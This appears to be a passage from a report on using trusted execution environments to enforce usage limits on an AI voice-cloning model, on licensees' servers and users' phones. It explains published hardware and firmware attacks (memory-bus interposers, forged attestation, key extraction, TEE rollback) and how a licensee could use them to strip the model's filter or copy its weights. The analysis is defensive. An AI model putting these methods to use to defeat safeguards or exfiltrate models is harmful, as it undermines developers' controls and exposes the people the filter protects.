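| EPYC 9005 | 5 |

The key server needs a separate minimum patch level for each chip model. A single minimum of 5 would accept old 7003 and 9004 chips missing two dozen levels of patches, while 28 would reject every patched 9005 chip.

This works even against a forged measurement, because a vulnerable machine can't sign with the key for a newer patch level. Intel's similar process, TCB recovery, marks machines without the latest fixes as out of date. Intel began sending out fixes for the five TDX flaws in September 2025, but planned to start TCB recovery for them only after the public disclosure in February 2026.

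The developer could require new firmware within, say, 30 days of its release, without waiting to learn what it fixes. That would close most of the gap before disclosure, but it would lock out honest licensees whose server makers are slow to supply the update. The developer also has to deal with enclaves that are already running, since they received the model's key under the old minimum. If the developer's server issues permission for each block of clips, it can demand a fresh report before the next block. Neither measure can recover a model that a licensee copied before the deadline.

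### When the patch level can be forged

The whole repair cycle depends on the chip's secret seed, from which AMD derives the signing key for each patch level. Shen and Qin describe the derivation. In simplified form, it is:

s(v) = H applied 255 − v times to s

Here s is the secret seed, H is a hash function and v is the firmware's version number, from 0 to 255. Version 28 gets the seed hashed 227 times, and version 29 gets it hashed 226 times. Firmware with version 29 can compute the value for version 28 by hashing once more, but going from 28 to 29 would mean reversing the hash, which is infeasible. Anyone with the original seed can compute the value for every version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet.

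Shen and Qin extracted that seed from an EPYC 7413, a 7003-series chip, using only software. They first used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor. They found that the chip blocks software from reading the fuses that store the seed but not from writing to them, and used this to work out what the fuses contained. An earlier team had obtained seeds by disturbing the chip's voltage, which required opening the machine.

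A licensee with the seed can sign a report for any program at any patch level, and the report will verify against AMD's certificates. The 2021 flaw is in code that AMD built permanently into the chip, and an attacker can load the old firmware, take the seed and then claim to have the newest version. AMD's mitigation does not prevent this because it relied on attestation to expose old firmware.

Shen and Qin told AMD about the second part of the attack in April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack first requires a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. That is a poor answer for anyone who relies on attestation, because the signing keys are meant to keep a flaw in old firmware from affecting newer versions. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on one model, but all server chips of that generation have the same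 permanent code. The voice-cloning developer should therefore remove the EPYC 7003 series from its permitted list, whatever patch level those chips report.

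## Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

A licensee that keeps its servers on its own premises can open the case and reach the memory bus, the wires that carry data between the processor and the memory chips. The data on those wires is encrypted, but an attacker can still learn from repeated patterns by watching it for long enough, or interfere with it to put old data back. Both attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

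Researchers have published four such attacks since September 2025. DDR4 and DDR5 are the two latest generations of server memory.

| Attack | Made public | Memory | Cost | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Watches traffic |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects traffic |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Watches traffic |
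| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards writes |

### What server TEEs gave up

The first SGX chips, made for personal computers, could protect up to 512 megabytes of memory and checked that nobody had altered the data or replaced it with an older copy. According to *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues' summary of their TEE.fail attack, Intel dropped these checks on servers to protect up to a terabyte.

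To check freshness, a processor needs a version number for each 64-byte piece of memory, and it must protect those numbers from tampering. There are about 8 million of these pieces in 512 megabytes and 17 billion in a terabyte, so the extra storage and checking would be a heavy burden on a server.

Intel's server chips now use the deterministic encryption already described for AMD's, in which the ciphertext C depends only on the key k, the address a and the data m. The older SGX chips also mixed in a value n that changed with every write:

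C = E(k, a, n, m)

Intel (2025) explains that without such a value, someone with physical access who sees many ciphertexts can build a dictionary of them. Suppose a 16-byte block of the voice-cloning enclave's memory holds only an account's clip count, from 0 to 20, so it has 21 possible ciphertexts. A licensee who watches the block while making 20 clips can recognise each value from then on. An old ciphertext also still decrypts correctly if someone puts it back at the same address.

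Intel writes that this encryption works best when an attacker sees the ciphertext only once, for instance after cutting the power and removing the memory modules. Its paper sets out what TDX and SGX protect against in the default mode and in an optional mode called cryptographic integrity:

| Attack on memory | Default mode | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads, alters or replays it | Protected | Protected |
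| Someone with physical access reads it | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Someone with physical access alters it | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Someone with physical access replays it | Not protected | Not protected |

The optional mode stores a short authentication code T with each 64-byte piece of memory. In simplified form:

T = MAC(K, a, C)

K is a secret key in the processor, and anyone who changes C without knowing it will almost certainly produce a mismatch. But an attacker can save C and T together and restore both later, and the check will pass because neither value depends on when the processor wrote it.

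Programmers can make dictionaries less useful by mixing random values into their data. Intel warns that doing this once only makes the dictionary larger. The program has to change the random value at every write, which takes extra memory. That might be worthwhile for an encryption key, but hardly for a whole voice model.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

WireTap uses a dictionary of ciphertexts to steal a key from Intel's Quoting Enclave, the program that signs SGX attestation reports. An attacker with that key can pose as genuine SGX hardware, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*.

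An engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, describes the results in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The WireTap researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes and showed that the attack worked against four blockchain networks. They used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, which then sent them the secret seed that its enclaves share. The voice-cloning developer's key server would be vulnerable in the same way if it sent the model's key to anyone with a valid report.

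Battering RAM changes the memory traffic as well as watching it. Keysight (2025) explains that the board makes two addresses point to the same memory, so an attacker can copy ciphertext from one protected region to another. The machine's firmware checks for duplicate addresses at start-up, but the board creates them afterwards. SGX uses one key for all the enclave memory on a processor, so an attacker's own enclave can decrypt ciphertext copied from another. The researchers could read and change any SGX enclave's memory and falsify attestation on AMD SEV-SNP.

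### TEE.fail

DDR5 memory is faster than DDR4, and earlier researchers had put the cost of watching a memory bus at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues watched a DDR5 bus for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, and attacked a fifth-generation Intel Xeon and an AMD Zen 5 system. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

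On Intel machines, SGX and TDX attestation both depend on one Intel-signed enclave, which holds the machine's provisioning key. This key certifies the attestation keys that sign reports. The researchers recovered the provisioning key by observing the enclave produce a single signature.

A signature of this type consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer calculates s from the message's hash h, the private key d and a secret number k, chosen anew for each signature:

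s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

Here n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

The signing program uses k a few bits at a time to look up entries in a table of precomputed values. The researchers matched ciphertexts in memory to work out which entries the program had used, and so recovered k.

The provisioning key came from a machine with Intel's best status, "UpToDate", which means it has all the required patches. With that key, the researchers could sign reports for any program on any computer, even one without a TEE. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, they forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification as UpToDate.

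They also got past NVIDIA's attestation by forging the Intel report and presenting an NVIDIA report from someone else's computer as their own. A notebook program and a chat interface for a language model then passed both checks while running without TEE protection. A licensee of the voice-cloning tool could therefore receive the model's key on an ordinary GPU server, save the model and drop all three rules.

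Better protection for Intel's attestation enclaves wouldn't be enough. In another test, Chuang and colleagues ignored those enclaves and took a private key from a Secret Network enclave, which gave them the network's master key. An attacker could similarly look for the voice model's decryption key.

On AMD's chips, researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, although the program used constant-time code and the chip supported ciphertext hiding, which has no effect on someone who reads the wires. The test didn't expose AMD's own attestation key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) singles out SGX and TDX as designs that keep the attestation key in main memory, where a physical attacker can reach it.

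### DDRop

TEE.fail can only read memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that prevents the processor from updating it. When the processor writes new data, the board makes the memory module discard the write without alerting the processor. The processor later reads the old data, which decrypts correctly. Like CacheWarp, this could undo an increase in an account's clip count without a restart.

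According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to alter traffic on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX machine. Its board is harder to notice than earlier DDR5 equipment, which was bulky and needed slower memory. It runs at full speed, and someone can install it in minutes. The $159 price covers one set of parts from an order of ten, but not assembly or research.

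The most serious results concern TDX's page tables, which control what memory each virtual machine can use. Intel's trusted firmware creates a new table by filling it with empty entries. If the board discards those writes, the table keeps whatever data was there before, which an attacker can prepare in advance. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any address in the computer, and this step worked every time.

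The researchers used it in two ways:

- **Reading someone else's enclave.** They corrupted the settings of a running virtual machine until its debugging switch came on, then copied its memory in readable form and put the original settings back. Each attempt had a 50% chance of turning the switch on, so if attempts are independent, five would succeed about 97% of the time. This works only in TDX's default mode.
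- **Forging a measurement.** They started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's firmware then issued a valid attestation report with the false measurement. This works in both modes.

Cryptographic integrity mode doesn't prevent the forgery because the attacker changes only their own virtual machine's records, which the processor encrypts with that machine's key. The mode is designed to catch tampering between machines that use different keys.

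A voice-cloning licensee could use either method. In the default mode, it could start the genuine enclave, wait for the developer to send the model's key, and copy the decrypted model. In the stronger mode, it could start a program with no rules and give it the approved measurement. Requiring the stronger mode would prevent only the first attack. *Mior* produces a similar forgery on AMD chips using software alone, but firmware updates can fix the flaw it exploits.

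### Why one stolen key can vouch for anything

An Intel attestation report is the last link in a chain of signatures:

1. Intel signs a certificate for a machine's provisioning key.
2. The provisioning key signs an attestation key.
3. The attestation key signs the report, including the measurement.

The relying party can check all these signatures, but they show only that the signer had the right keys. Someone with a stolen provisioning key can create and certify their own attestation key, then forge reports for any program, as an attacker could with the key extracted in the Foreshadow attack. They no longer need the original machine, and they can give copies of the key to others.

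This continues until relying parties reject the machine's certificate. First, someone has to notice the theft and report it to the chip maker, which then has to publish the revocation. Sakurai warns that this can take time. A licensee that attacks a server in its own workshop has no reason to report it, so the developer may never learn of the attack.

Security updates give the machine new keys, but a licensee that still has the machine can install the update and repeat the attack. The TEE.fail attack took about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

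The chip maker's certificate limits the damage somewhat because it includes a number that identifies the chip. Someone who steals a chip's key can lie about the program but can't make the report appear to come from a different chip, so the developer's list of permitted chips still blocks keys from unlisted machines. The list doesn't help against an attack on an approved chip.

Someone may also have stolen the keys before the approval. In the Intel forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod asked how a buyer of second-hand processors could be sure no one had extracted the keys months or years earlier. Inspecting the server room would reveal nothing wrong, because the thief could be forging reports from somewhere else.

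Each additional licensee makes a leak more likely. The Ritual engineer points out that sharing a secret with several operators makes it less safe, even though running the same task with several operators makes the results more trustworthy, because one honest operator can expose a wrong answer. If each of ten licensees independently had a 5% chance of extracting the voice model, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Anyone who obtained a copy of the leaked model could then use it without the usage policy being enforced.

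### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD say their protections don't cover physical attacks like these. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel (2025) said in response to WireTap and Battering RAM that it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It later said that TEE.fail didn't change its position. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also ruled out a microcode fix for memory encryption on existing processors.

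The companies had already disclosed the limits. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the changes that brought SGX to larger servers. Intel says this paper, originally from 2021, already stated what the encryption could not do. Intel's white paper on TDX also says TDX does not defend against physical replay of memory. By October 2025, eleven months before DDRop became public, the security company Fortanix had warned Intel of a possible attack with a replaying interposer.

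The chip makers' position, like ANSSI's advice to choose a trusted provider, is of little use to a developer whose licensee keeps the server on its own premises. Chuang and colleagues describe the same mismatch in blockchain networks, where many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. But the chip makers assume that the operator will keep attackers away from the hardware.

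Intel suggested the cryptographic integrity mode as additional protection against Battering RAM. It also advised relying parties to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. The second suggestion matters more for a policy that has to bind an unwilling operator, because DDRop can forge a measurement even with the cryptographic integrity mode on.

### Can a guarded data centre keep attackers out?

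One target in the TEE.fail paper was BuilderNet, a system in which operators assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain inside TDX virtual machines. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets and place its own trades ahead of its users' trades without being detected.

Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a test copy in a laboratory. Operators of the real system must use approved cloud companies, and BuilderNet checks their network addresses as well as their attestation reports. Flashbots said it therefore didn't need to change anything.

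The researchers showed that TDX alone doesn't protect BuilderNet from someone with physical access to the machine, and Flashbots relies on cloud companies to keep such people away, so both sides can be right. Other networks also rely on limiting who has access to the machines. Secret Labs said that the measures it took after WireTap also covered TEE.fail. In the Ritual engineer's survey, every network that published a response either already restricted who could run a machine or began doing so.

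Large data centres provide real protection. Google's have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, according to the same survey. An outsider would struggle to install a circuit board there, and an insider would risk being seen or reported.

De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways around the guards: a dishonest technician or contractor, tampering before the machine is delivered, and legal compulsion. DDRop makes the first two easier than they were with TEE.fail. The attacker needs only one short visit, or none if a board is installed during shipping, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

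But the attacker must also control the hypervisor and the BIOS, so bribing a technician isn't enough when a licensee rents an ordinary confidential virtual machine. The licensee would also need help from someone who administers the cloud company's software. A licensee that rents an entire physical server may control the hypervisor and the BIOS itself, in which case one technician could be enough. The voice-cloning developer should therefore specify which kinds of machine licensees may rent, as well as which companies they may rent from.

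Legal compulsion is harder to assess. The Ritual engineer emphasises national security letters, which are secret US government demands for records, and counts more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The engineer speculates that such a letter could make a chip maker hand over the keys to individual processors. US law limits these letters to certain customer records, but a government may have other legal powers over a cloud company or chip maker, and the customer might never hear about their use. This matters for a frontier model that a foreign government wants, but probably much less for a voice-cloning limit of 20 clips a day.

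### Proving who has the machine

A relying party that depends on a data centre's guards has to know whether the machine is in that data centre, and an ordinary attestation report doesn't show this. The Ritual engineer observes that anyone can download the start-up firmware for Google's confidential virtual machines and run it at home. The resulting TDX report would look the same as one from Google's data centre, because Google doesn't sign a statement that the machine is its own.

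Several schemes add that missing statement:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | The owner, or someone signing on its behalf | SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a TPM | Confidential virtual machines |
| Proof of Cloud | Witnesses from an alliance of organisations | Chips in the alliance's registry |
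| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA |

VLEK stands for Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key. As Sakurai describes it, AMD keeps a secret seed for each registered cloud company and uses it to derive a signing key for a particular machine. The machine signs its reports with that key instead of the chip's own, so the relying party can see which company the report came from. AMD appears to offer VLEKs only to cloud companies.

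Intel's version does not change the chip's key but adds a separate certificate. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a machine with a given identity number belongs to a named owner. The relying party compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence. Intel has started releasing the tools, including a first version of a program that extracts the identity numbers, which Benny_Intel announced in the Intel forum post *Platform Ownership Endorsements*.

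The endorsement is only as trustworthy as whoever signs it, as Bronk and colleagues acknowledge. There is also no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods. A cloud company could therefore sell a server in its second year, and the buyer's machine would still appear to be in the company's data centre. To prevent this, the company should factory-reset the server, which gives it a new identity number that the old endorsement no longer matches.

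Data Center Execution Assurance uses a TPM (a small security chip that some rollback defences also use) or a virtual version of one. The enclave's report authenticates a key in the TPM, and the cloud company certifies that the TPM is its own. This links the enclave to the company, but it adds another component that could have flaws. Sakurai cites delays of about 300 milliseconds for a signed statement from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical chip.

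Proof of Cloud is for cases where the hosting company can't or won't sign anything. Members of an alliance inspect a machine in person and record which chip is at which site, and a majority of members must approve each addition. When the Ritual engineer reviewed it, only this inspection was in use. Planned levels would add TPM checks and continuous monitoring. Inspecting every processor by hand is slow, but the relying party doesn't have to take one company's word.

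TEE Anchor is the simplest of the five. An organisation reads each chip's identity number and uses its own key to sign a certificate containing that number. A relying party checks the attestation report as usual, then compares the number in the report with the one in the certificate. In Sakurai's tests, the second check added 5.2 milliseconds on TDX and 5.5 on SGX. The organisation can revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Sakurai tested the Arm version in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

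The comparison works even if an attacker has stolen a key from a different machine, because that key's certificate has the wrong chip number. It fails if the key was stolen from a chip that the organisation later bought and certified, as with Elod's second-hand processor. Sakurai leaves it to the organisation to guard against tampering in the supply chain, and lists resettable identity numbers as future work.

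Sakurai also argues that TEE Anchor would protect attested TLS against relay attacks, in which an attacker uses a stolen key to get between a client and an enclave. This follows only if keys leak solely through physical attacks. Sakurai excludes bugs in the enclave's program, but an attacker who stole a key through such a bug could relay a connection even to a physically secure machine.

### The operator is trusted again

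None of these schemes repairs the memory encryption. They identify the organisation that guards the machines, and the relying party then has to trust that organisation not to attack them. Comparing the large cloud companies, the Ritual engineer concludes that in practice "you trust the operator". One reader asked whether this meant that TEEs don't work and people should simply trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The engineer answered that the companies' custody of the machines makes up for the hardware's specific weakness, but conceded that government compulsion remains a problem.

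Dionna Glaze, who worked on the firmware of Google's confidential virtual machines, goes further in a remark quoted in the essay, calling it a mistake to try to remove the host from the list of trusted parties. Glaze sees the technology as a way to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

This concession matters less for the voice-cloning developer, because the party it distrusts is the licensee. If the licensee rents from a large cloud company, as suggested earlier, and that company vouches for the hardware, the TEE still keeps the licensee's administrators out of the enclave and makes theft harder for most of the cloud company's staff.

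Whether a developer can check where an enclave is running depends on the cloud company. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that AWS and Microsoft Azure both sign statements linking an enclave to their own infrastructure. Google did not do so for ordinary confidential virtual machines, though it signs reports for its Confidential Space service. Hosting companies such as OVH and OpenMetal offered no such statement. On Azure, the processor's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software, and a virtual TPM reports what the customer runs on top. Microsoft has published that layer's source code, but outsiders can't confirm that it matches the running version. A developer who uses Azure therefore gets evidence of where the machine is but has to trust more of Microsoft's code.

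New hardware could eventually reduce this dependence. Flashbots has started the Trustless TEE Initiative, which aims to build chips that remain secure in an attacker's hands. One part of the initiative is a signing chip that would regenerate its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. The Ritual engineer says the signing chip alone is a four-year programme.

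Until then, if a licensee insists on using its own building, the developer has two poor options. The licensee can sign an ownership certificate for its servers, but the developer would then have to trust the company it set out to restrain. Alternatively, an outside inspector could lock the server room and seal the machines, but would then have to keep checking the seals.

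## Enforcing a policy on the user's own device

The developer can require a licensee to rent servers in a guarded data centre, but it can't require that of someone who runs the voice-cloning tool on their own phone or laptop. That person may want to remove the rules and can spend years trying.

Unless the tool must work entirely offline, the developer's server can at least request evidence about the device before sending anything useful.

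### What a phone or laptop can prove

| Feature | What it vouches for | Does it cover the AI model and its filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Key attestation on Android | The phone's secure hardware created a particular key | No |
| Apple's App Attest | A genuine app on a genuine Apple device sent this request | Only as part of the app, and only if iOS or macOS is sound |
| Google's Play Integrity | The app matches Google Play's copy and runs on a certified Android device | Only as part of the app, and only if Android is sound |
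| Protected virtual machines on Android | Code runs separately from the rest of Android | It could, if the developer is able to use one |

Most Android phones have a TEE based on Arm TrustZone. It runs small programs called trusted applications, which handle jobs such as fingerprint checks and payments. *Not To Be Trusted*, a talk by 0ddc0de, gannimo and Philipp at a hacker conference in December 2025, explains that the TEE accepts only code signed by the vendor, even after the owner has taken full control of Android. The voice-cloning developer therefore can't put its filter there without an agreement with each phone maker.

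An ordinary app can ask the TEE to create and guard a key. Android lets the app attach conditions to the key, such as an expiry date or a limit on how often it can be used. A limit on key use wouldn't enforce the limit of 20 clips a day, because once the app has decrypted the voice model into ordinary memory, it doesn't need the key again. Bove (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study on the Prevalence and Usage of TEE-based Features*, found that only 6.7% of 170,550 popular Android apps called these key functions directly, while most use went through other companies' code libraries. *KeyDroid* (2025), a survey of 490,119 apps, identifies the lack of performance figures as a major barrier to wider use.

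App Attest instead lets the developer's server check whether a request comes from the real app. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes the procedure. The app creates a key on the device, and Apple certifies it. The server checks the certificate and stores the public key. The app then signs important requests with the private key and includes a counter that must increase each time. The evidence also includes the app's version and whether it came from the App Store. According to Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), the service now works on Macs with macOS 27. The server should trust a Mac's key only if the evidence shows that the system's main protections are on.

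Developers have to take some of this on trust. In the forum thread *How does Apple certify the keys and queries of an application*, a developer asked how Apple recognises an unofficial copy of an app. An Apple support engineer didn't know, and found nothing about App Attest in Apple's guide to its security features.

Play Integrity is Google's equivalent. Google's *Integrity verdicts* explains that the server gets separate results for the app, the device and the user's account. The device result has several levels. The basic level allows an unlocked phone with an uncertified system. The next level requires a certified device and, on Android 13 or later, hardware evidence that the phone started an approved system. The strong level also requires security updates from the past year. Google moved all apps to these stricter tests in May 2025, according to Android Enterprise's *Google Play Integrity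 API behavioral changes*.

Neither service checks the AI model separately. If the app downloads the model after installation, the app has to compare the file's hash with an expected value, and the server has to trust the operating system to run that check unaltered. An attacker who controls the operating system could change the model, or replace the filter's "refused" with "allowed" before the app signs its request. The phone may still pass the service's checks. *Trust Dies in Darkness* (Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool, 2022) cites earlier attacks that took over Android without changing the start-up records that attestation covers.

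Protected virtual machines could cover more, since a filter and a small voice model could run inside one. Google introduced them with Android 13, and a small hypervisor beneath Android keeps the rest of the phone's software out of their memory. But Google designed them first for Android's own components, so a developer can't assume that an app from the Play Store can use them on every phone. The relying party also has to trust the hypervisor and the phone's start-up code.

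Laptops with an enclave have a similar gap. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRA-TLS* that an SGX attestation report covers the enclave but not the ordinary program that calls it. A malicious program can load the genuine enclave, alter its inputs and outputs, and still obtain a valid report. Their remedy is a background program that measures the calling program while it runs. This works only if nobody can modify the Linux kernel after start-up. A company might accept that assumption for its own servers, but a laptop's owner can search for a kernel flaw for as long as they like. Generating the audio inside the enclave, as in the licensee's case, leaves the calling program little to tamper with.

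### Intel's withdrawal of SGX

New consumer laptops no longer offer SGX. Intel dropped it from its 11th- and 12th-generation Core processors, which left it only on servers. In January 2022, an Intel support page listed no plans to remove it from servers, but in October 2026 Intel announced that its Diamond Rapids server chips would be the last with SGX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that existing machines will have support into the early 2030s, while Intel concentrates on TDX.

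Designs such as CACTI, which counts a user's actions in an SGX enclave on their own computer, need hardware that Intel no longer puts in new PCs. TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can't replace SGX on laptops because they are features of server processors. A new Windows laptop usually has a TPM, which can report what software started but doesn't run the developer's code. Anyone who relies on a particular TEE to enforce a policy should plan for the manufacturer to withdraw it.

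### What happened to copy protection

Film companies have tried for decades to control what people do with discs on their own machines. CCC's talk *Full AACSess* describes the first version of AACS, the encryption system for high-definition discs. The system's operators revoked leaked keys, but people regularly extracted new ones from software updates and PlayStation 3 firmware.

For Ultra HD Blu-ray, the operators kept the second version's specification secret and required stronger hardware. To play the discs on a PC, a buyer needed Windows 10, an Intel processor with SGX, and PowerDVD, whose enclave held the decryption keys.

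*SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes a successful attack on this arrangement. The attackers used Foreshadow to extract the attestation keys from an old computer whose Core i7-6820HQ processor lacked the relevant patches. With those keys, they could sign their own attestation reports and run PowerDVD's enclave code outside SGX. The server that hands out the disc keys did not detect the forgery and sent them the disc keys, which anyone could then use to play the discs without SGX.

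The server could have refused the old computer, because its attestation status was "out of date", but PowerDVD accepted such machines. Installing the patch meant updating the BIOS, which most people watching a film can't reasonably be expected to do. The same researchers studied six SGX flaws and found that computer makers took almost two months to release patches after the flaws became public. The voice-cloning developer can demand prompt updates from a licensee with professional administrators, but it would lose many of its honest customers if it demanded them from home users.

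Those customers suffered anyway when Intel removed SGX, because licensed software couldn't play the discs on newer PCs.

Google's Widevine, which protects streamed video, is more flexible because it can work with or without a TEE. At its highest level, L1, the device decrypts and processes the video inside a TEE. At the lowest, L3, ordinary software does this. Streaming services commonly reserve their best picture quality for L1, so an attacker who breaks L3 usually gets lower-quality video. *Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) describes a flaw in the Widevine trusted application, which runs inside the TEE, on Samsung phones. Samsung fixed it on the Galaxy A10 and S10, but only the A10 blocked the old version from loading. The researchers loaded the flawed version on an up-to-date S10 and made it crash, though they didn't report extracting video keys.

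Copy protection has a discouraging record, but its job is harder than enforcing some AI policies. Once one person has copied a film, everybody can share the file without breaking the protection again. A fraudster needs a new clip for each victim's family, so a filter that stops most attempts still does some good. Protecting the voice model itself is much more like protecting a film, since everyone can use a single leaked copy.

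### How phone TEEs have failed

Busch and colleagues studied how well phones resist rollback to older versions of code. A phone can store the minimum version number it will accept for each trusted application. If the manufacturer fixes a flaw but doesn't raise that minimum, the phone's owner can load the old version from earlier firmware and attack it.

Researchers collected 35,541 trusted applications from 1,330 firmware releases for 51 phone models and checked them for 37 known flaws. They found 2,582 vulnerable copies. Manufacturers had blocked the old version in only 22 cases. On the newest firmware, 29 of the 51 models would still accept at least one flawed application.

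| Manufacturer | Models studied | Models that still accepted a flawed application |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 22 | 16 |
| Oppo | 9 | 5 |
| Xiaomi | 9 | 4 |
| Vivo | 7 | 4 |
| Transsion | 4 | 0 |

The lower numbers don't mean that the other manufacturers did better, because only Samsung used the minimum version to block old applications, and many of the other phones had no publicly known flaws to look for. On one such Xiaomi phone, the researchers could load every old application they tried.

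When manufacturers did block a flawed version, they did so an average of 99 days after the flaw became public. On one group of newer Samsung phones, the average was 245 days. Raising the minimum accepted version on one model can also help attackers, because it suggests that the old version, which other models may still accept, has a serious flaw.

A flaw in Samsung's key storage was more direct. Shakevsky and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled Android could extract keys that were supposed to stay in the TEE. The phone encrypts each key and lets Android store the result. In simplified form:

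C = P ⊕ S

P is the key being stored, C is the encrypted version and S is a stream of random-looking bits. The symbol ⊕ means that the phone combines them bit by bit. S depends on a secret in the phone and a starting value that should never repeat. On the Galaxy S9, an app could choose the starting value. The attacker could therefore store a key they already knew, P₂, with the same S, and calculate the secret one:

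P₁ = C₁ ⊕ C₂ ⊕ P₂

The S10, S20 and S21 added fresh randomness, but an attacker could make them use the older format. About 100 million phones were affected. The researchers also defeated Secure Key Import, which lets a server send a key directly to a phone's TEE, as a developer might do with the key for a voice model. Samsung patched the two problems in August and October 2021, each about three months after the researchers reported it.

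Protection has improved since then, but unevenly. Samsung told Busch and colleagues that it blocks old trusted applications on models released after the Galaxy S22, and that it couldn't add this protection to the vulnerable older models. Google's Pixel 6 and later phones don't load trusted applications separately. The other manufacturers hadn't replied when the study appeared. In the 2025 talk, 0ddc0de and colleagues said missing rollback protection was still widespread. They loaded an old trusted application on a fully updated Xiaomi Redmi Note 11, then used another flaw to reach the phone's highest privilege level.

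Google's strong integrity level doesn't solve this, because it checks how recent a phone's updates are, and Busch and colleagues broke into fully updated phones.

### What evasion costs each user

Any of these attacks may take an expert months, but most people who use it will only have to download the result. The average cost to each person is:

c = F/N + m

F is the cost of developing the attack, N is the number of people who share it, and m is each person's additional cost. Dividing c by the number of days until someone blocks the attack gives a cost per day. The figures in the example below are invented, except for the 99-day delay, which comes from Busch and colleagues.

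| What people share | F | N | m | Days | Cost per person | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key used by every copy of the app | $20,000 | 5,000 | $0 | 99 | $4 | $0.04 |
| A program that each person runs on their own device | $20,000 | 5,000 | $10 | 99 | $14 | $0.14 |
| Instructions for a hardware attack on each device | $20,000 | 5,000 | $500 | 99 | $504 | $5.09 |
| A genuine phone that signs other people's requests | $300 | 10 | $0 | 30 | $30 | $1.00 |
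| The decrypted voice model | $20,000 | 5,000 | $0 | No end | $4 | Close to zero |

Making the shared key twice as hard to steal would cost each attacker only $4 more. Giving every device its own key, in hardware that has to be attacked one device at a time, would cost each attacker $500 more. Individual keys also make revocation easier, because the developer can block a single device without disturbing anyone else. If a shared key leaks, the developer has to replace it on every honest user's device.

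All enclaves on Secret Network, the blockchain that the WireTap attack later compromised, held the same key, so extracting it from one machine was enough to decrypt every private transaction since the current chain began. A flaw that exposed the key became public on 9 August 2022, and the network stopped accepting new machines on 4 October. According to SGX.Fail, anyone who had joined with a vulnerable machine by then could keep the encrypted key and extract it later.

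Individual device keys don't protect the voice model in the same way, because every device decrypts the same model. One person could carry out the expensive hardware attack and publish the decrypted model. This is the strongest reason not to put a valuable model on users' devices and rely on a TEE to protect it.

An attacker using the genuine phone in the table doesn't need to break its TEE. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* warns that abusers commonly collect valid results from real devices and pass them to bots. Google therefore reports roughly how many requests an app has made on a device in the past hour. Apple reports approximately how many different keys an app has created on a device over 30 days. The example assumes that the developer blocks the phone after ten users. Google also stores three yes-or-no marks for each device, which survive a factory reset, so the developer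 can recognise the phone if its owner tries again.

The $504 cost would deter someone who wants five extra clips for a birthday video, but not a fraudster who expects to take thousands of dollars from a victim.

### Ways round that need no attack

A user, like a licensee, can evade the policy by switching to an open-weight voice model, which may take almost no effort. App Attest and Play Integrity can't prevent this, because they only help the developer control whether its server responds to its own app.

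Users can also record the output. If the tool limits a clip to 30 days or lets it play only inside the app, someone can play it through a loudspeaker and record it on another phone. The new recording has no expiry date and no digital signature. Film companies tried to prevent similar copying with HDCP, which encrypts the video on its way to the screen, but a camera can still film the screen. The HDCP software was also one of the old trusted applications that Busch and colleagues exploited on the Galaxy S10.

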